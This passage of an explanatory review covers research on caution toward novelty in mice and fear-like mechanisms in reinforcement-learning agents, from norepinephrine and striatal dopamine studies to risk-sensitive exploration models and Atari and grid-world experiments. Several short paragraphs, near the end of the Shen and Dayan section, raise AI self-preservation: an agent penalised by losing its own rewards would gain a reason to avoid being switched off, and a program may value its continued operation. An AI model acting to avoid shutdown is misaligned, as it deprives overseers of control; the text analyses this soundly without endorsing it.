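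A toxin that damages norepinephrine neurons had the opposite effect on feeding. In *The Neurotoxin DSP-4 Dysregulates the Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine System*, treated mice took longer than untreated mice to eat in a new arena, though not in their home cages. The researchers suggest that the surviving neurons became overactive to compensate for the damage. That would reconcile the result with the genetic studies, but it does not easily explain why the treated mice also moved less during their first hour in a new cage, as Lustberg's mice had done with no norepinephrine at all. Fear might have kept the treated mice still. Measuring norepinephrine release during the tests would help show whether the surviving neurons were overactive.

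### From surprise to caution

There is good evidence that norepinephrine contributes to caution in unfamiliar places. Stimulating the locus coeruleus with light immediately made normal mice behave more anxiously, while mice that could not make norepinephrine resisted the effect. Norepinephrine can therefore make an animal more cautious even when nothing around it is dangerous.

Norepinephrine does not always make animals hesitate. The mice with the lever hesitated more without it. Shea's *Complementary influences of noradrenaline and dopamine in orchestrating a motivated social behavior* describes how norepinephrine release invigorates mother mice as they carry stray pups back to the nest. The effect of norepinephrine seems to depend on what the animal is already doing and where in the brain it arrives. Breton-Provencher and colleagues found that the signal for carrying out the task and the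 signal following a bad outcome reached different sets of brain regions.

The 2005 theory does not imply caution either, because a failed prediction can be good or bad for the animal, as with the mismatch signals in the hippocampus. Piccin's rats received unexpected rewards when the rule changed, so the useful response was to try the newly rewarded action, and stopping would have delayed them. The norepinephrine signal also accounts for how unreliable the world normally is, but the animal still needs a separate estimate of danger to decide whether to explore or withdraw.

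### Noise, change and a safe default

An alarm that responds to raw prediction error doesn't account for how unreliable a source normally is. Suppose an artificial agent downloads files from two servers, one that fails 10% of the time and one that fails 40%, and sounds an alarm after three failures in a row from the same server. If the failure rates stay the same, the alarm first sounds after an average of about 1,110 requests to the first server but only 24 to the second.

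The designer could stop most of the false alarms by requiring seven failures in a row. But if the reliable server began to fail half the time, the agent would take 254 requests on average to notice, compared with 14 under the original setting. The agent can avoid this trade-off by estimating each server's normal failure rate separately, because it can then be quick to suspect the reliable server and slow to suspect the other.

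In Yu and Dayan's simulation with weak norepinephrine, the learner kept raising its estimate of ordinary unreliability until a real change looked normal. An artificial agent that updates its estimated failure rates after every error could make the same mistake. Yu and Dayan partly guard against this by having the learner also declare a change if expected uncertainty passes a fixed limit, although they say this part of the theory still needs evidence.

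They also accept that their acetylcholine signal combines randomness that will always remain with ignorance that experience can reduce. A cautious agent that has used a server only twice does not know how often the server fails. If the agent treats that ignorance as expected uncertainty, the rule raises its threshold for alarm, so it tolerates failures most from the servers it knows least about.

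The published rule treats a false alarm and a missed change as equally bad, since it declares a change as soon as one is more likely than not. Nesse's argument about smoke detectors suggests adjusting this. If missing a change does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the rule becomes:

NE > ACh/(5 + ACh)

For the cue that fails 10% of the time, the threshold falls from 17% to 2%.

Once an agent detects that the world has changed, it needs something to do. Yu and Dayan's learner spends ten trials without any assumed cue before it makes a new guess, and nothing bad can happen to it in that time. An agent acting in the world may not have such a safe pause. Computers handle interrupts safely because somebody has written the response in advance, such as saving data when the power is about to fail.

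That response should not rely on the model the agent has just abandoned. If a delivery robot finds that its map is wrong, driving home using the same map is a poor default. Slowing down and using its sensors to find a clear place to stop would depend much less on the map.

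## Computing when to approach a new object (2013 to 2025)

An animal that has stopped at a safe distance from something new still has to decide whether to go closer, how long to stay and when to come back. Some researchers treat these decisions as a calculation. In the Wanderer model of 2013, a simulated animal's pattern of exploration depends on a single parameter, how much predation it expects. More recent models have had to match detailed recordings of real mice, which differ from one another and change their behaviour as they learn.

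### Twenty-six mice and a harmless object

In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022), Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues gave 26 mice two days to get used to an open arena, then put an unfamiliar object near one corner and recorded the mice over four more days. The mice could move freely, and the object never did anything. An overhead camera and tracking software followed each mouse's nose and tail.

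In the first ten minutes with the object, every mouse approached it with its tail behind, then retreated. Akiti and colleagues treat this tail-behind approach as risk assessment. Some mice later began to bring their tails closer to the object than their noses, which the researchers treat as a sign of engagement. Other mice never did. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated at 0.87 with the time it spent there on the second. It did not correlate significantly with the time the mouse had spent in that corner before the object appeared, so the mice differed in their response to the object rather than in their liking for the corner.

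In another experiment, nine mice encountered a new object and nine encountered a familiar one in an arena where they had never seen it. Both groups at first kept their tails behind them. The mice that knew the object soon exposed their tails and spent more time near it. Akiti and colleagues conclude that an object's unexpected appearance is enough to trigger risk assessment, and that unfamiliarity with the object delays engagement.

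### A threat prediction supplied by novelty

The dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, respond strongly to new or intense stimuli but not reliably to reward. Akiti and colleagues used a toxin to kill these neurons in 17 mice and compared them with 17 mice given a sham treatment. At first, all the mice still approached the object with their tails behind them, but the toxin-treated mice later exposed their tails more often and spent more time near the object.

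The researchers also used software that divides movement into short, recurring units. One unit was a cautious approach, and a cautious retreat usually followed it. Both were rarer in the treated mice, but the retreat still followed the approach about as reliably. Akiti and colleagues infer that a mouse decides how it will retreat before it approaches. In other mice, a sensor detected dopamine release at about the moment the mouse turned back, and the size of this release predicted differences in behaviour between individuals.

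Akiti and colleagues explain these results with a model in which novelty supplies an initial prediction of threat, and experience then corrects it. The learning rule resembles the one for reward. If T(s) is the threat that the mouse predicts at place s, the prediction error is roughly:

δ = harm + γT(s′) − T(s)

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a harmless object can come to repel a mouse. On its way to the object, the mouse passes a far point and then a near point. At first it predicts a threat of 10 at the object and none at either point. With each visit, the prediction at each point moves halfway towards the prediction at the next place on the path, and the prediction at the object moves halfway to zero because no harm follows.

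| Uneventful visits | Threat at far point | Threat at near point | Threat at object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.25 |

The predicted threat at the object falls from the start, but the predicted threat at the far point rises. A mouse that turns back at the far point whenever the prediction there exceeds 3 will do so on its fourth approach, although by then it rates the object as nearly harmless. If the object's starting value were 5, the prediction at the far point would never exceed 1.9 and the mouse would keep approaching. Differences in the starting value could therefore make some mice avoid the object while others engage with it.

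*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) argues that a single fixed starting value cannot explain why mice alternate between approach and retreat. Mahajan and Seymour have proposed a model that combines several value estimates with different starting points, weighted by the animal's current belief about danger. A model could also explain the alternation by making the danger depend on how long the animal has stayed.

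### A hazard that rises during each visit

*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) applied this approach to the same 26 mice. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, the agent does not know the true probabilities of events. It keeps beliefs about them, and its planning takes into account what it would learn from each action.

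Shen and Dayan's agent starts at a "nest", which stands for everywhere away from the object. It can approach the object cautiously or confidently and stay for two, three or four turns. While there, it allows for the possibility that a predator will detect it, in which case it would either escape or die. A cautious approach would improve its chance of escaping, but a confident one yields more information per turn. The real arena contained no predator, so detection happens only in the agent's planning.

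The hazard h(τ) is the chance of detection at turn τ of a visit:

h(τ) = h(τ−1) + [1 − h(τ−1)] × μ(τ)

Here μ(τ) is the agent's estimate of the danger that turn τ adds, and h(1) is 0. If μ is 0.10 for each of the next three turns, the hazard is 0.10 at the second turn, 0.19 at the third and 0.27 at the fourth. The hazard resets when the agent returns to the nest, as if the predator had forgotten the agent. Several short visits can therefore be better than one long one, which would explain why the mice kept retreating from an object that did nothing.

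### How short visits preserve a belief in danger

The agent is also unsure about each μ. It represents its belief as a Beta(a, b) distribution, which works like a record of past detections (a) and uneventful trials (b). The mean is a/(a + b), and each new uneventful trial adds 1 to b.

A Beta(1, 9) belief and a Beta(10, 90) belief about the chance of detection both have a mean of 0.10. After ten uneventful trials, the first becomes Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 0.05, and the second becomes Beta(10, 100), with a mean of about 0.091. The second would need 100 uneventful trials in total to reach a mean of 0.05.

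The length of the visits also matters, because an agent that leaves after two turns learns nothing about the third and fourth. If all three μ values start at Beta(1, 9) and each visit counts as one trial for every turn it reaches, the hazard at the fourth turn starts at 27%. Ten uneventful visits of four turns lower it to 14%, but ten of two turns lower it only to 23%. If the values start at Beta(10, 90) instead, ten uneventful visits of two turns lower it only to 26%.

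In what Shen and Dayan call self-censoring, an agent that expects long visits to be dangerous makes only short ones, so it never collects the evidence that would show long visits to be safe.

### A reward for information that runs out

The agent also needs a reason to approach an object that has never given it anything. Shen and Dayan supply a bonus for exploring, drawn from a pool G that starts at G₀:

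bonus per turn = ωG

next G = (1 − ω)G + f, up to a maximum of G₀

ω is the share of the pool that the agent collects in one turn at the object, and it is slightly larger for a confident approach. The pool refills by f each turn, including turns at the nest, because the agent may forget what it learned or the object may have changed. The agent has a further reason to investigate the hazard, since finding out that the object is safe would let it collect more later.

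Shen and Dayan set ω for a confident turn at 1.1/G₀, so the first such turn yields a bonus of 1.1 whatever the size of the pool. A larger pool makes the attraction last longer. If the pool does not refill, ten confident turns reduce the bonus to 0.34 when G₀ is 10, but only to 0.62 when G₀ is 20.

### Weighing the worst outcomes

The last part of the model is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of possible outcomes. When α is 1, this is the ordinary average. A smaller α makes the agent more averse to risk.

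Suppose a visit gains 1 unit if nothing happens and loses 10 if harm occurs, with a 5% chance of harm. The ordinary average is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so the visit is worthwhile. If α is 0.5, the agent considers only the worst half of the possibilities. The 5% chance of harm makes up a tenth of that half, so the value is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the agent stays away.

Shen and Dayan's agent applies CVaR afresh at every step:

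V(now) = reward + γ × CVaRα of V(next)

The agent chooses the action that makes V(now) largest, using beliefs it updates as it goes. This method is called nested conditional value at risk (CVaR). Applying CVaR directly to the distribution of total future reward is simpler, but it can lead an agent to abandon its earlier plan.

### The fit to brave and timid mice

For each mouse, Shen and Dayan summarised the recordings in a few numbers, such as when its style of approach changed and how long its visits lasted. They then simulated the model with many settings and kept those that best matched the mouse's numbers. They use "brave" and "timid" as labels for patterns of behaviour.

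| Group | Mice | Behaviour | Fitted beliefs about long visits | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Switched to confident approach, later spent less time near the object | Low hazard, easily revised | Higher |
| Intermediate | 5 | Switched to confident approach, with no later decline | In between | In between |
| Timid | 9 | Never switched | High hazard, slow to change | Lower |

In the model, all the mice began cautiously because their estimates of the danger at the second turn were similar across the groups, averaging 0.22 in brave mice and 0.28 in timid ones. The brave mice's estimates then fell faster than their exploration pools drained, so longer and more confident visits became worthwhile. The timid mice's pools ran low first, and what remained no longer outweighed the danger, so they waited at the nest until the pool had refilled enough for another brief visit.

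The model implies that even the timid mice would eventually approach with confidence, because all the evidence they gather suggests that the object is safe. The experiment ended too soon to test this. The model also implies that a timid mouse would become confident sooner if it were made to stay near the object.

Some mice made shorter visits over time, which the model cannot reproduce, and it poorly reproduces sudden jumps from short visits to long ones. Shen and Dayan also adjusted nine parameters for each mouse to match only four or five summary numbers, so the close fit is weak evidence that mice make this calculation.

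### Why the same caution can have different causes

A high estimate of danger and a strong aversion to risk can produce the same behaviour. The table extends the invented example in which a visit gains 1 unit if nothing happens.

| Agent | Estimated chance of harm | Loss if harmed | α | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 10% | 10 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Risk-averse | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
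| Attached to what it could lose | 5% | 21 | 1 | −0.1 |

All three agents stay away, so an observer could not tell them apart. Shen and Dayan found the same problem in their fits, where a lower α could offset a lower estimate of hazard. They matched the mice equally well with α fixed at 1 and only the hazard beliefs varying. Varying α alone did not work, because changing α cannot reproduce a mouse that stays for three turns but never for four. The model can therefore reproduce these mice without risk aversion, but not without different beliefs about hazard.

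Shen and Dayan also tested the fitting method on simulated mice whose settings they knew. It recovered the size and refill rate of the exploration pool well, but α and the hazard beliefs poorly. Another reason for caution about α is that its fitted value was higher for the mice that met a familiar object than for the brave mice that met a new one. That would be odd if α measured a stable trait, but not if it partly reflected differences in belief.

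An experimenter would need other situations to tell the causes apart. If long experience taught all three agents in the table that the true chance of harm was 5%, the pessimistic agent would start to visit and the other two would not. The experimenter could then replace the possible loss with a different one that both remaining agents rate at 10. The risk-averse agent would still refuse, but the agent that had rated the original loss as worse would accept. Shen and Dayan think a real test would need a series of environments, because it is hard to convince an animal that any one place will never change.

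An artificial agent's caution leaves its motives ambiguous in the same way. A program that avoids an unfamiliar command may overestimate the danger, give extra weight to the worst cases or place a high value on something it could lose. It might value its own continued operation, but the avoidance alone is no evidence of that. Mahajan and Seymour add that an agent may avoid danger early because it expects to fail to avoid it later. They list distinguishing this belief from CVaR as an open problem.

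### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published the reviewers' comments on the paper with Shen and Dayan's replies. One reviewer pointed out that the effect of an initial belief should fade with experience while the effect of risk aversion should persist, but the analysis could not separate them. Shen and Dayan agreed, and changed the abstract to describe brave mice as only "potentially" more neutral towards risk.

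Another reviewer objected that the experiment was too simple to determine the mice's internal states, and asked which other models would fit. Shen and Dayan replied that they knew of no other model of risk-sensitive exploration, and that Akiti and colleagues' model covers fewer features of the behaviour. They also accepted that the mice might not be calculating anything during the experiment, and could instead be following a ready-made routine that produces the same choices. This matters for design because an agent that runs a fixed routine might not adapt as a planner would when the consequences of its actions change.

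The same reviewer questioned whether the mice had any reason to regard the arena as safe. Shen and Dayan answered that the mice spent less time in the centre once the object was there, so they were probably avoiding the object. But this measurement does not rule out the possibility that the object made the whole arena seem more dangerous.

The reviewers also asked how the model relates to the brain. Shen and Dayan suggest that dopamine in the tail of the striatum might set either the initial belief about hazard or the harm assigned to the threat, which they held fixed. They have not tested either idea.

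### Thirsty mice and a charging monster

Later experiments on the same dopamine neurons offered mice a reward for facing a threat. In Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, thirsty mice left a shelter to fetch water in an arena with a "monster" at the far end. When a mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster moved back and forth and made a loud noise, without ever causing pain, until the mouse returned to the shelter.

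All 24 mice crossed the line the first time, but most then fled without reaching the water. On later trials that day, they increasingly turned back before the line. A motionless monster had little effect on mice that had never seen it move, but it kept most mice from the water if they had seen it charge the day before.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged but not when the mouse received water. A larger monster produced a larger dopamine response and more avoidance. Mice with stronger responses also avoided the monster more (correlation 0.69). The researchers found that this dopamine promoted avoidance even when avoiding the monster meant losing water. Neurons with D1 dopamine receptors promoted avoidance, while neurons with D2 receptors suppressed it and helped the mice overcome the threat.

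Over several days the mice collected more water, but they hurried back to the shelter as fast as before. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues conclude that the mice still predicted the threat but had learned to act despite it. In Shen and Dayan's model, by contrast, brave mice grow bolder mainly because their estimate of the hazard falls. Water is worth more to a thirsty mouse than information about a harmless object, so a mouse might accept a hazard it still predicts. That alone does not explain why the mice became more willing to accept the hazard over several days, but a change in the balance between the two types of neuron might.

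### What a designer could take from the model

Shen and Dayan's model produces short inspections, retreats and growing confidence from beliefs, rewards and penalties, without a variable for fear. A designer could build these into an artificial agent, but some of the model's assumptions fit the threat from predators better than the risks of running software. In the model, returning to the nest resets the hazard, but pausing a program halfway through a risky operation may leave the risk unchanged. The rule of adding 1 to b also works only while nothing bad happens. After a harmful event, the agent would have to work out which stage was dangerous, and the exact calculation is intractable in general.

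Self-censoring would also be a practical problem, because an agent that always abandons an unfamiliar tool after one cautious step will never learn whether the later steps are safe. Its designer could run those steps under supervision, or in a disposable copy of the system, and give the agent the results. Results from a copy would be reliable only to the extent that it resembled the real system. An attacker could also behave well until the agent became less cautious, and Shen and Dayan note that a sophisticated predator could exploit their agent in this way.

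The model also treats death as the bad outcome. Dying carries a penalty and ends the agent's chance to collect more rewards, so the agent is cautious in order to survive. The formulas would work with other outcomes. "Detection" could stand for a command going wrong, and the loss could be somebody's only copy of a file. The designer would then penalize the agent for that loss and let it continue. If the bad outcome still ended the agent's own rewards, the same calculation would give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

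## Artificial agents given a learned fear (from 2016)

Shen and Dayan fitted their model to mice, but other researchers have built fear-like mechanisms into artificial agents to test whether the agents then come to less harm. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) is the later version of an early attempt from 2016. Lipton and colleagues had noticed that agents built on neural networks learn to avoid a disaster, forget about it, and then run into it again.

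### A classifier for approaching catastrophe

The forgetting results from how these agents learn. Lipton and colleagues studied the deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring and trains on a store of past experiences. Once the agent avoids disasters, they make up a vanishing share of its training data, and its estimates can drift until it again predicts high reward for disastrous actions. A large penalty for disaster does not solve this, because the network forgets the penalty too.

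Lipton and colleagues therefore added a second network, the fear model. It estimates the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow situation s within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the agent saves the situations just before it in a store of dangerous examples. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples, so the dangerous ones never become rare in its training data.

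The first network normally moves its estimate for an action towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the best value it expects from the next situation, s′. Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty:

new target = usual target − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one test game, λ was 40 and the agent could earn at most 1 per turn, so a 10% chance of imminent catastrophe lowered the target by 4.

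Such a penalty could also discourage the agent from useful actions. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on this loss for rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate fear model. If the best possible policy enters the danger zone with a probability of at most ε, the best policy under the penalty loses at most λε in average reward. When ε is 0.01, this limit is 0.005 for a λ of 0.5, but 0.4 for a λ of 40, which is a large part of the maximum reward. The guarantee is therefore useful only when good policies rarely enter the danger zone. It also applies to the policy that training should end with, and does not limit the number of catastrophes during training.

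### Fewer deaths in some games

In the game with the strong penalty, a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. The ordinary network soon learned to stay on the hill, but later drifted into always moving uphill and died. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs.

Fear also helped an agent balance a pole on a moving cart, provided the warning came early enough. With a fear radius of five steps, the estimate of danger on some runs rose only when it was too late to keep the pole from falling, so Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20 steps.

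Lipton and colleagues then tried three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, the agent with fear scored more and lost fewer lives. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it learned to score while the ordinary agent never did. In *Seaquest*, it scored more but lost lives at about the same rate. They suggest that it may have learned to trade lives for points, which is possible because the penalty and the points count toward the same total.

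Intrinsic fear does not protect an agent from its first catastrophe, because the fear model starts with random settings and learns from catastrophes the agent has already reached. It is therefore more like bait shyness, which a rat develops after a food makes it ill, than neophobia, which a rat shows before any illness.

### Fear taught by examples

One alternative is to show the agent what danger looks like. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, took inspiration from parents who warn children about a hot stove. Their agent moves through a simulated environment called Sidewalk, sees only part of its surroundings, and earns a reward only if it reaches a goal. Entering a deadly place ends the episode without a penalty, so the agent gets no direct signal that dying was bad.

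The researchers trained a network with an external memory on 38 short sequences that approached a deadly place and 38 that did not. The network compresses three successive views into a list of numbers and measures how similar that list is to what it has stored. From this it estimates the probability that the agent is repeating a dangerous approach. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a penalty proportional to that probability. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning method, then trains the agent on the sum of penalties and rewards.

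Comparing sequences matters because the same object can be dangerous or harmless depending on what the agent is doing. An earlier version evaluated single images and produced a small penalty all the time. The agent could therefore do best by ending episodes quickly, and its episodes were about half as long as those of an agent without fear.

The results below are averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes, with a limit of 150 steps per episode.

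| Agent | Average steps per episode | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |

Episodes also end when an agent reaches the goal, but this happened so rarely that episode length mainly measures survival. The agents with fear survived longer than the agent without it at the low and middle thresholds, but not at the high threshold, where only a close match to the examples brought a penalty. The difference between the low and middle thresholds is smaller than the variation around each average, so the results do not show which is safer.

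None of these agents learned the task. Methods that start from a known good policy earn about 0.77 in the same environment. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the failure to the training method, which explores poorly. They report that the agent without fear never found the goal, but some of the others occasionally did, most often at the high threshold.

They also compare the low threshold to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people may treat irrelevant features as signs of danger. The resemblance is limited, because a lower threshold penalises more situations by design, so the agent's wider avoidance doesn't show why people become anxious.

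This agent can learn its fear without dying, but somebody has to know the danger and collect examples of it. A danger unlike the 38 sequences might bring no penalty. Sanchez and colleagues advise against using the method in critical infrastructure, because a badly set threshold could lead to unexpected risk-taking.

### A separate memory for harm

Both kinds of agent add the fear penalty to the reward and learn from the total. In an ordinary total, later gains can cancel early losses. Suppose each painful step subtracts 0.1. Leaving discounting aside, a route with five painful steps and a reward of 1 at the end is worth 0.5. If the reward were 10, a route with 95 painful steps would be worth just as much. This makes sense if pain does nothing except lower the total. But if damage builds up, the body or machine may break before the agent reaches the reward that was supposed to make up for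 it, and an agent that is still exploring has not learned how much damage it can take.

In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose keeping a separate record of harm, as the brain seems to do. They distinguish instrumental control, which chooses actions by their learned consequences, from Pavlovian control. Pavlovian control learns which places or cues predict harm and triggers a ready-made response, such as withdrawal, even when that does not help.

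In their model, the agent weighs each action roughly as follows:

support = (1 − ω) × value of the action + ω × predicted pain

The second term, the predicted pain, applies only to withdrawal. The value of the action combines rewards and punishments as usual, but the predicted pain comes from punishments alone, so no reward can erase it. The more support an action has, the more likely the agent is to take it.

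In an invented example, approaching is worth 0.6, withdrawing is worth 0.2 and the predicted pain is 0.5. If ω is 0.5, the support is 0.30 for approaching and 0.35 for withdrawing, so the agent leans towards withdrawing. If ω is 0.2, the support is 0.48 for approaching and 0.26 for withdrawing, so it leans towards approaching.

The model sets ω by uncertainty:

ω = κ × average size of recent prediction errors, up to a maximum of 1

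Here κ is a scaling constant. The average is the attention term from the Pearce-Hall rule, which also helps explain latent inhibition. Fear therefore has more weight when events keep surprising the agent and less as it learns what to expect.

### Pain and detours in grid worlds

Mahajan and colleagues tested the model in simulated grids, where an agent had to reach a goal worth 1 and some squares inflicted pain of 0.1. One move in ten went astray. Over 1,000 episodes, agents with ω fixed at 0.5 suffered less pain but took more steps than agents with ω fixed at 0.1. At 0.9, they wandered so long without finding the goal that they did badly on both measures. With a flexible ω, agents suffered almost as little pain as at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Their ω settled at 0.42 rather than zero because the stray moves never became predictable.

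In another grid, a larger reward lay behind a painful patch, while a smaller one could be reached without pain. An agent without the fear system chose each about half the time. Fixed fear pushed agents towards the smaller reward, and the stronger it was, the less they learned about the value of the squares leading to the larger one. This protects an agent from immediate losses but also keeps it from learning the value of the reward it avoids.

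Too much fear can prolong harm. In a simulation meant to represent chronic pain, staying still kept hurting the agent. Agents with a constant fear weight struggled to leave, while those with a flexible weight overcame the fear and reached the goal.

The comparison somewhat favours the flexible agents, because the researchers searched for good settings for them in each environment but tried only a few fixed weights. They claim only that some settings ease the trade-off between safety and efficiency.

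The agents also had no fear of the unknown at the start. Their predicted pain and average error both began at zero in these simulations, so ω was zero until something surprised them. They began with a set of withdrawal actions, however, which the researchers obtained by training in the same environment with punishments only. One reviewer objected that this would expose a real agent to a lot of danger before it learned to avoid any. Mahajan and colleagues answered that evolution could have done the equivalent for animals. The designer of a machine would have to supply these actions some other way.

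Prediction errors also shrink when an agent predicts a serious harm accurately. The weight given to fear then falls although the danger remains, so the agent has to rely on its ordinary values to stay away.

### Jellyfish in virtual reality

To look for flexible fear in people, Mahajan and colleagues recruited 30 adults and analysed data from 28. In virtual reality, a jellyfish appeared and changed colour, and participants either touched it or withdrew their hand, then received an electric shock or nothing. One colour called for touching and another for withdrawing, and the right choice avoided a shock 80% of the time. For two other colours, participants at first received a shock half the time whatever they did. Halfway through the 240 trials, the right choice began to work for those colours too.

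Participants received 89 shocks on average. Random choices would have led to about 120 shocks, and perfect choices to about 66. The researchers expected fear to cause mistaken withdrawals, make withdrawing faster and make touching slower, and expected these effects to weaken as the outcomes became more predictable. None of their direct tests of these predictions was statistically significant. The closest was the test for a bias towards withdrawal in participants' choices during the first half (p = 0.0504).

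The evidence for flexible fear comes instead from comparing four models of the participants' behaviour. The scores in the table estimate how well each model would predict new data, and lower scores are better.

| Model | Score for choices | Score for choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Basic learning | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| With a general tendency to touch or withdraw | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| With fixed fear added | 7,948 | 12,296 |
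| With flexible fear instead | 7,864 | 12,206 |

The largest improvement came from a general tendency, which for most people was to touch the jellyfish. Fixed fear added little, and making it flexible added considerably more. But uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so flexible fear declined as people practised. Getting used to the shocks or the headset might produce a similar pattern. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also make some outcomes less certain in the second half.

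### Whether a weighted mixture is safe

A reviewer for eLife objected that mixing fear and reward by a fixed weight is not strictly "safe", because a large enough reward will still draw the agent to its death. In the invented example, if approaching were worth 6 instead of 0.6, withdrawing would have more support only when ω exceeded 0.92. A flexible ω has the same problem, since at any value below 1 some reward would outweigh the fear. The reviewer suggested discarding any line of action that passes a fixed threshold. This limit would hold however large the reward, but it would still depend on the agent predicting the harm correctly.

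Mahajan and colleagues replied by pointing to additions to their discussion, but these do not answer the point about lethal risks. They repeat that the separate memory of punishment survives larger rewards, as when the agent settled for a smaller reward. It does survive, but the agent can still act against it. Elsewhere in the paper they more fairly describe the limit on losses as soft.

The same reviewer doubted that the agent needed a separate fear system, since an ordinary agent might behave the same way if punishments counted for more. Mahajan and colleagues accepted this and no longer argue that the system is necessary. They propose it as one way a brain could make punishments count for more.

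Another reviewer asked whether conditional value at risk, which Shen and Dayan used, would work instead. The researchers agreed that it could produce similarly cautious choices but doubted it would explain faster withdrawals and slower approaches.

### A planner that keeps avoiding old dangers

Remembering harm can also make an agent avoid places that are no longer dangerous. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) simulates a hungry agent on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent can see all the food but cannot tell which pieces are poisonous. When it eats something poisonous or finds too little food, it leaves a trail of bad memory on the map, and its route planner penalizes routes through the marked squares.

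In one of Howard's two examples, the agent takes 12 moves to reach food 10 moves away, and bad memories account for 40% of the cost it assigns to its route. In the other, it goes to food five moves away although another piece is only four moves away. When the agent eats food, that food disappears and new food appears elsewhere, so a bad memory can remain after the poison that caused it is gone.

According to Howard, a single disastrous failure can be enough to make an agent avoid an option that might work next time. The two logged examples illustrate lasting avoidance, but they are weaker evidence that one failure is enough to cause it, because they do not show how many bad meals came before the detours. The detours are also short, and neither would matter much unless the agent repeated it often.

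Howard compares this to overgeneralised fear, in which an animal or person who has been harmed also comes to fear harmless things that resemble the source of the harm. But the planner attaches the bad memory to particular squares, so it penalises a harmless square because of its location, not its resemblance to a dangerous one. Sanchez's agent at a low threshold is closer to overgeneralised fear because it reacts to loose resemblance.

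The planner is more like the mice that still spent less time in their feeding area after the shocks there had stopped. Like Shen and Dayan's self-censoring agent, it seldom collects evidence that the danger has gone. Howard suggests weakening a penalty when repeated contact does no harm, and retesting options that the agent has come to avoid, but he reports no experiments on either remedy. The first would not help an agent that never makes contact, so such an agent would also need the second.

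### What the word "fear" refers to

In Lipton's agent, fear is an estimated probability multiplied by a constant. In Sanchez's it is a similarity score that triggers a penalty, in Mahajan's a bias towards withdrawal, and in Howard's an extra penalty on parts of a map. Each steers the agent away from harm, which is one of the things fear does in animals. All four could count as fear under Dorfman and colleagues' broad definition, which depends on what an internal state does.

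A definition that broad does not require feeling, and none of these studies offers evidence that the agents feel anything. If Lipton and colleagues had called their network a hazard estimator, the agent would have behaved the same. The people in virtual reality may well have been afraid, but the model fits their choices and reaction times, not their feelings. The researchers also recorded skin conductance, a common measure of bodily arousal, but movement made the data too noisy to use.

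As in Shen and Dayan's model, the agent does not have to be the one harmed. Lipton and colleagues counted lost lives as catastrophes because they were training agents to play games, but a designer could train the same kind of classifier on the steps that lead to a bystander being injured.

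## A direct comparison of mice and artificial agents (2025)

The agents with a learned fear worked in games and simulated grids that no animal had navigated, so nobody could compare their caution directly with an animal's. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) gave mice and artificial agents the same task in *Of Mice and Machines*. Eight thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena to reach water on the far side. Obstacles blocked much of the view, and a robot hunted the mice by driving to wherever it had last seen one, or to a random hidden spot if it could not see any. A mouse that came too close got a blast of air.

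The researchers then built a simulation with the same layout. The agent scored 1 for reaching the goal without being caught and −1 for being caught. It chose a move every quarter of a second and could see the robot only when nothing blocked the view. The main agent, TD-MPC2, learns a world model, plans three steps ahead with it, and uses learned value estimates for later steps.

### Similar success by different routes

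| Measure | Mice | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal without a capture | 86% | About 80% |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Runs that kept mostly to the walls | About 70% | 0% |
| Runs with a wait at the start | 27.7% | 0% |
| Average length of a run | 14.0 steps | 7.1 steps |

A run counted as including a wait if the mouse or agent hardly moved during the first six steps, or 1.5 seconds. The standard agent usually crossed the arena in under two seconds. Agents trained with two other learning algorithms also became reckless after enough training. The mice avoided the robot after a single blast of air, while the agents typically needed several.

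Han and colleagues conclude that such agents lack an instinct for self-preservation and readily risk "death" to save a little time. But the success rates of the mice and agents differ by only about six percentage points. In *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (2022), a planning program evaded a robot predator as well as live mice did. An agent can therefore do about as well as mice at this task without necessarily behaving the way they do.

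### What the mice had learned beforehand

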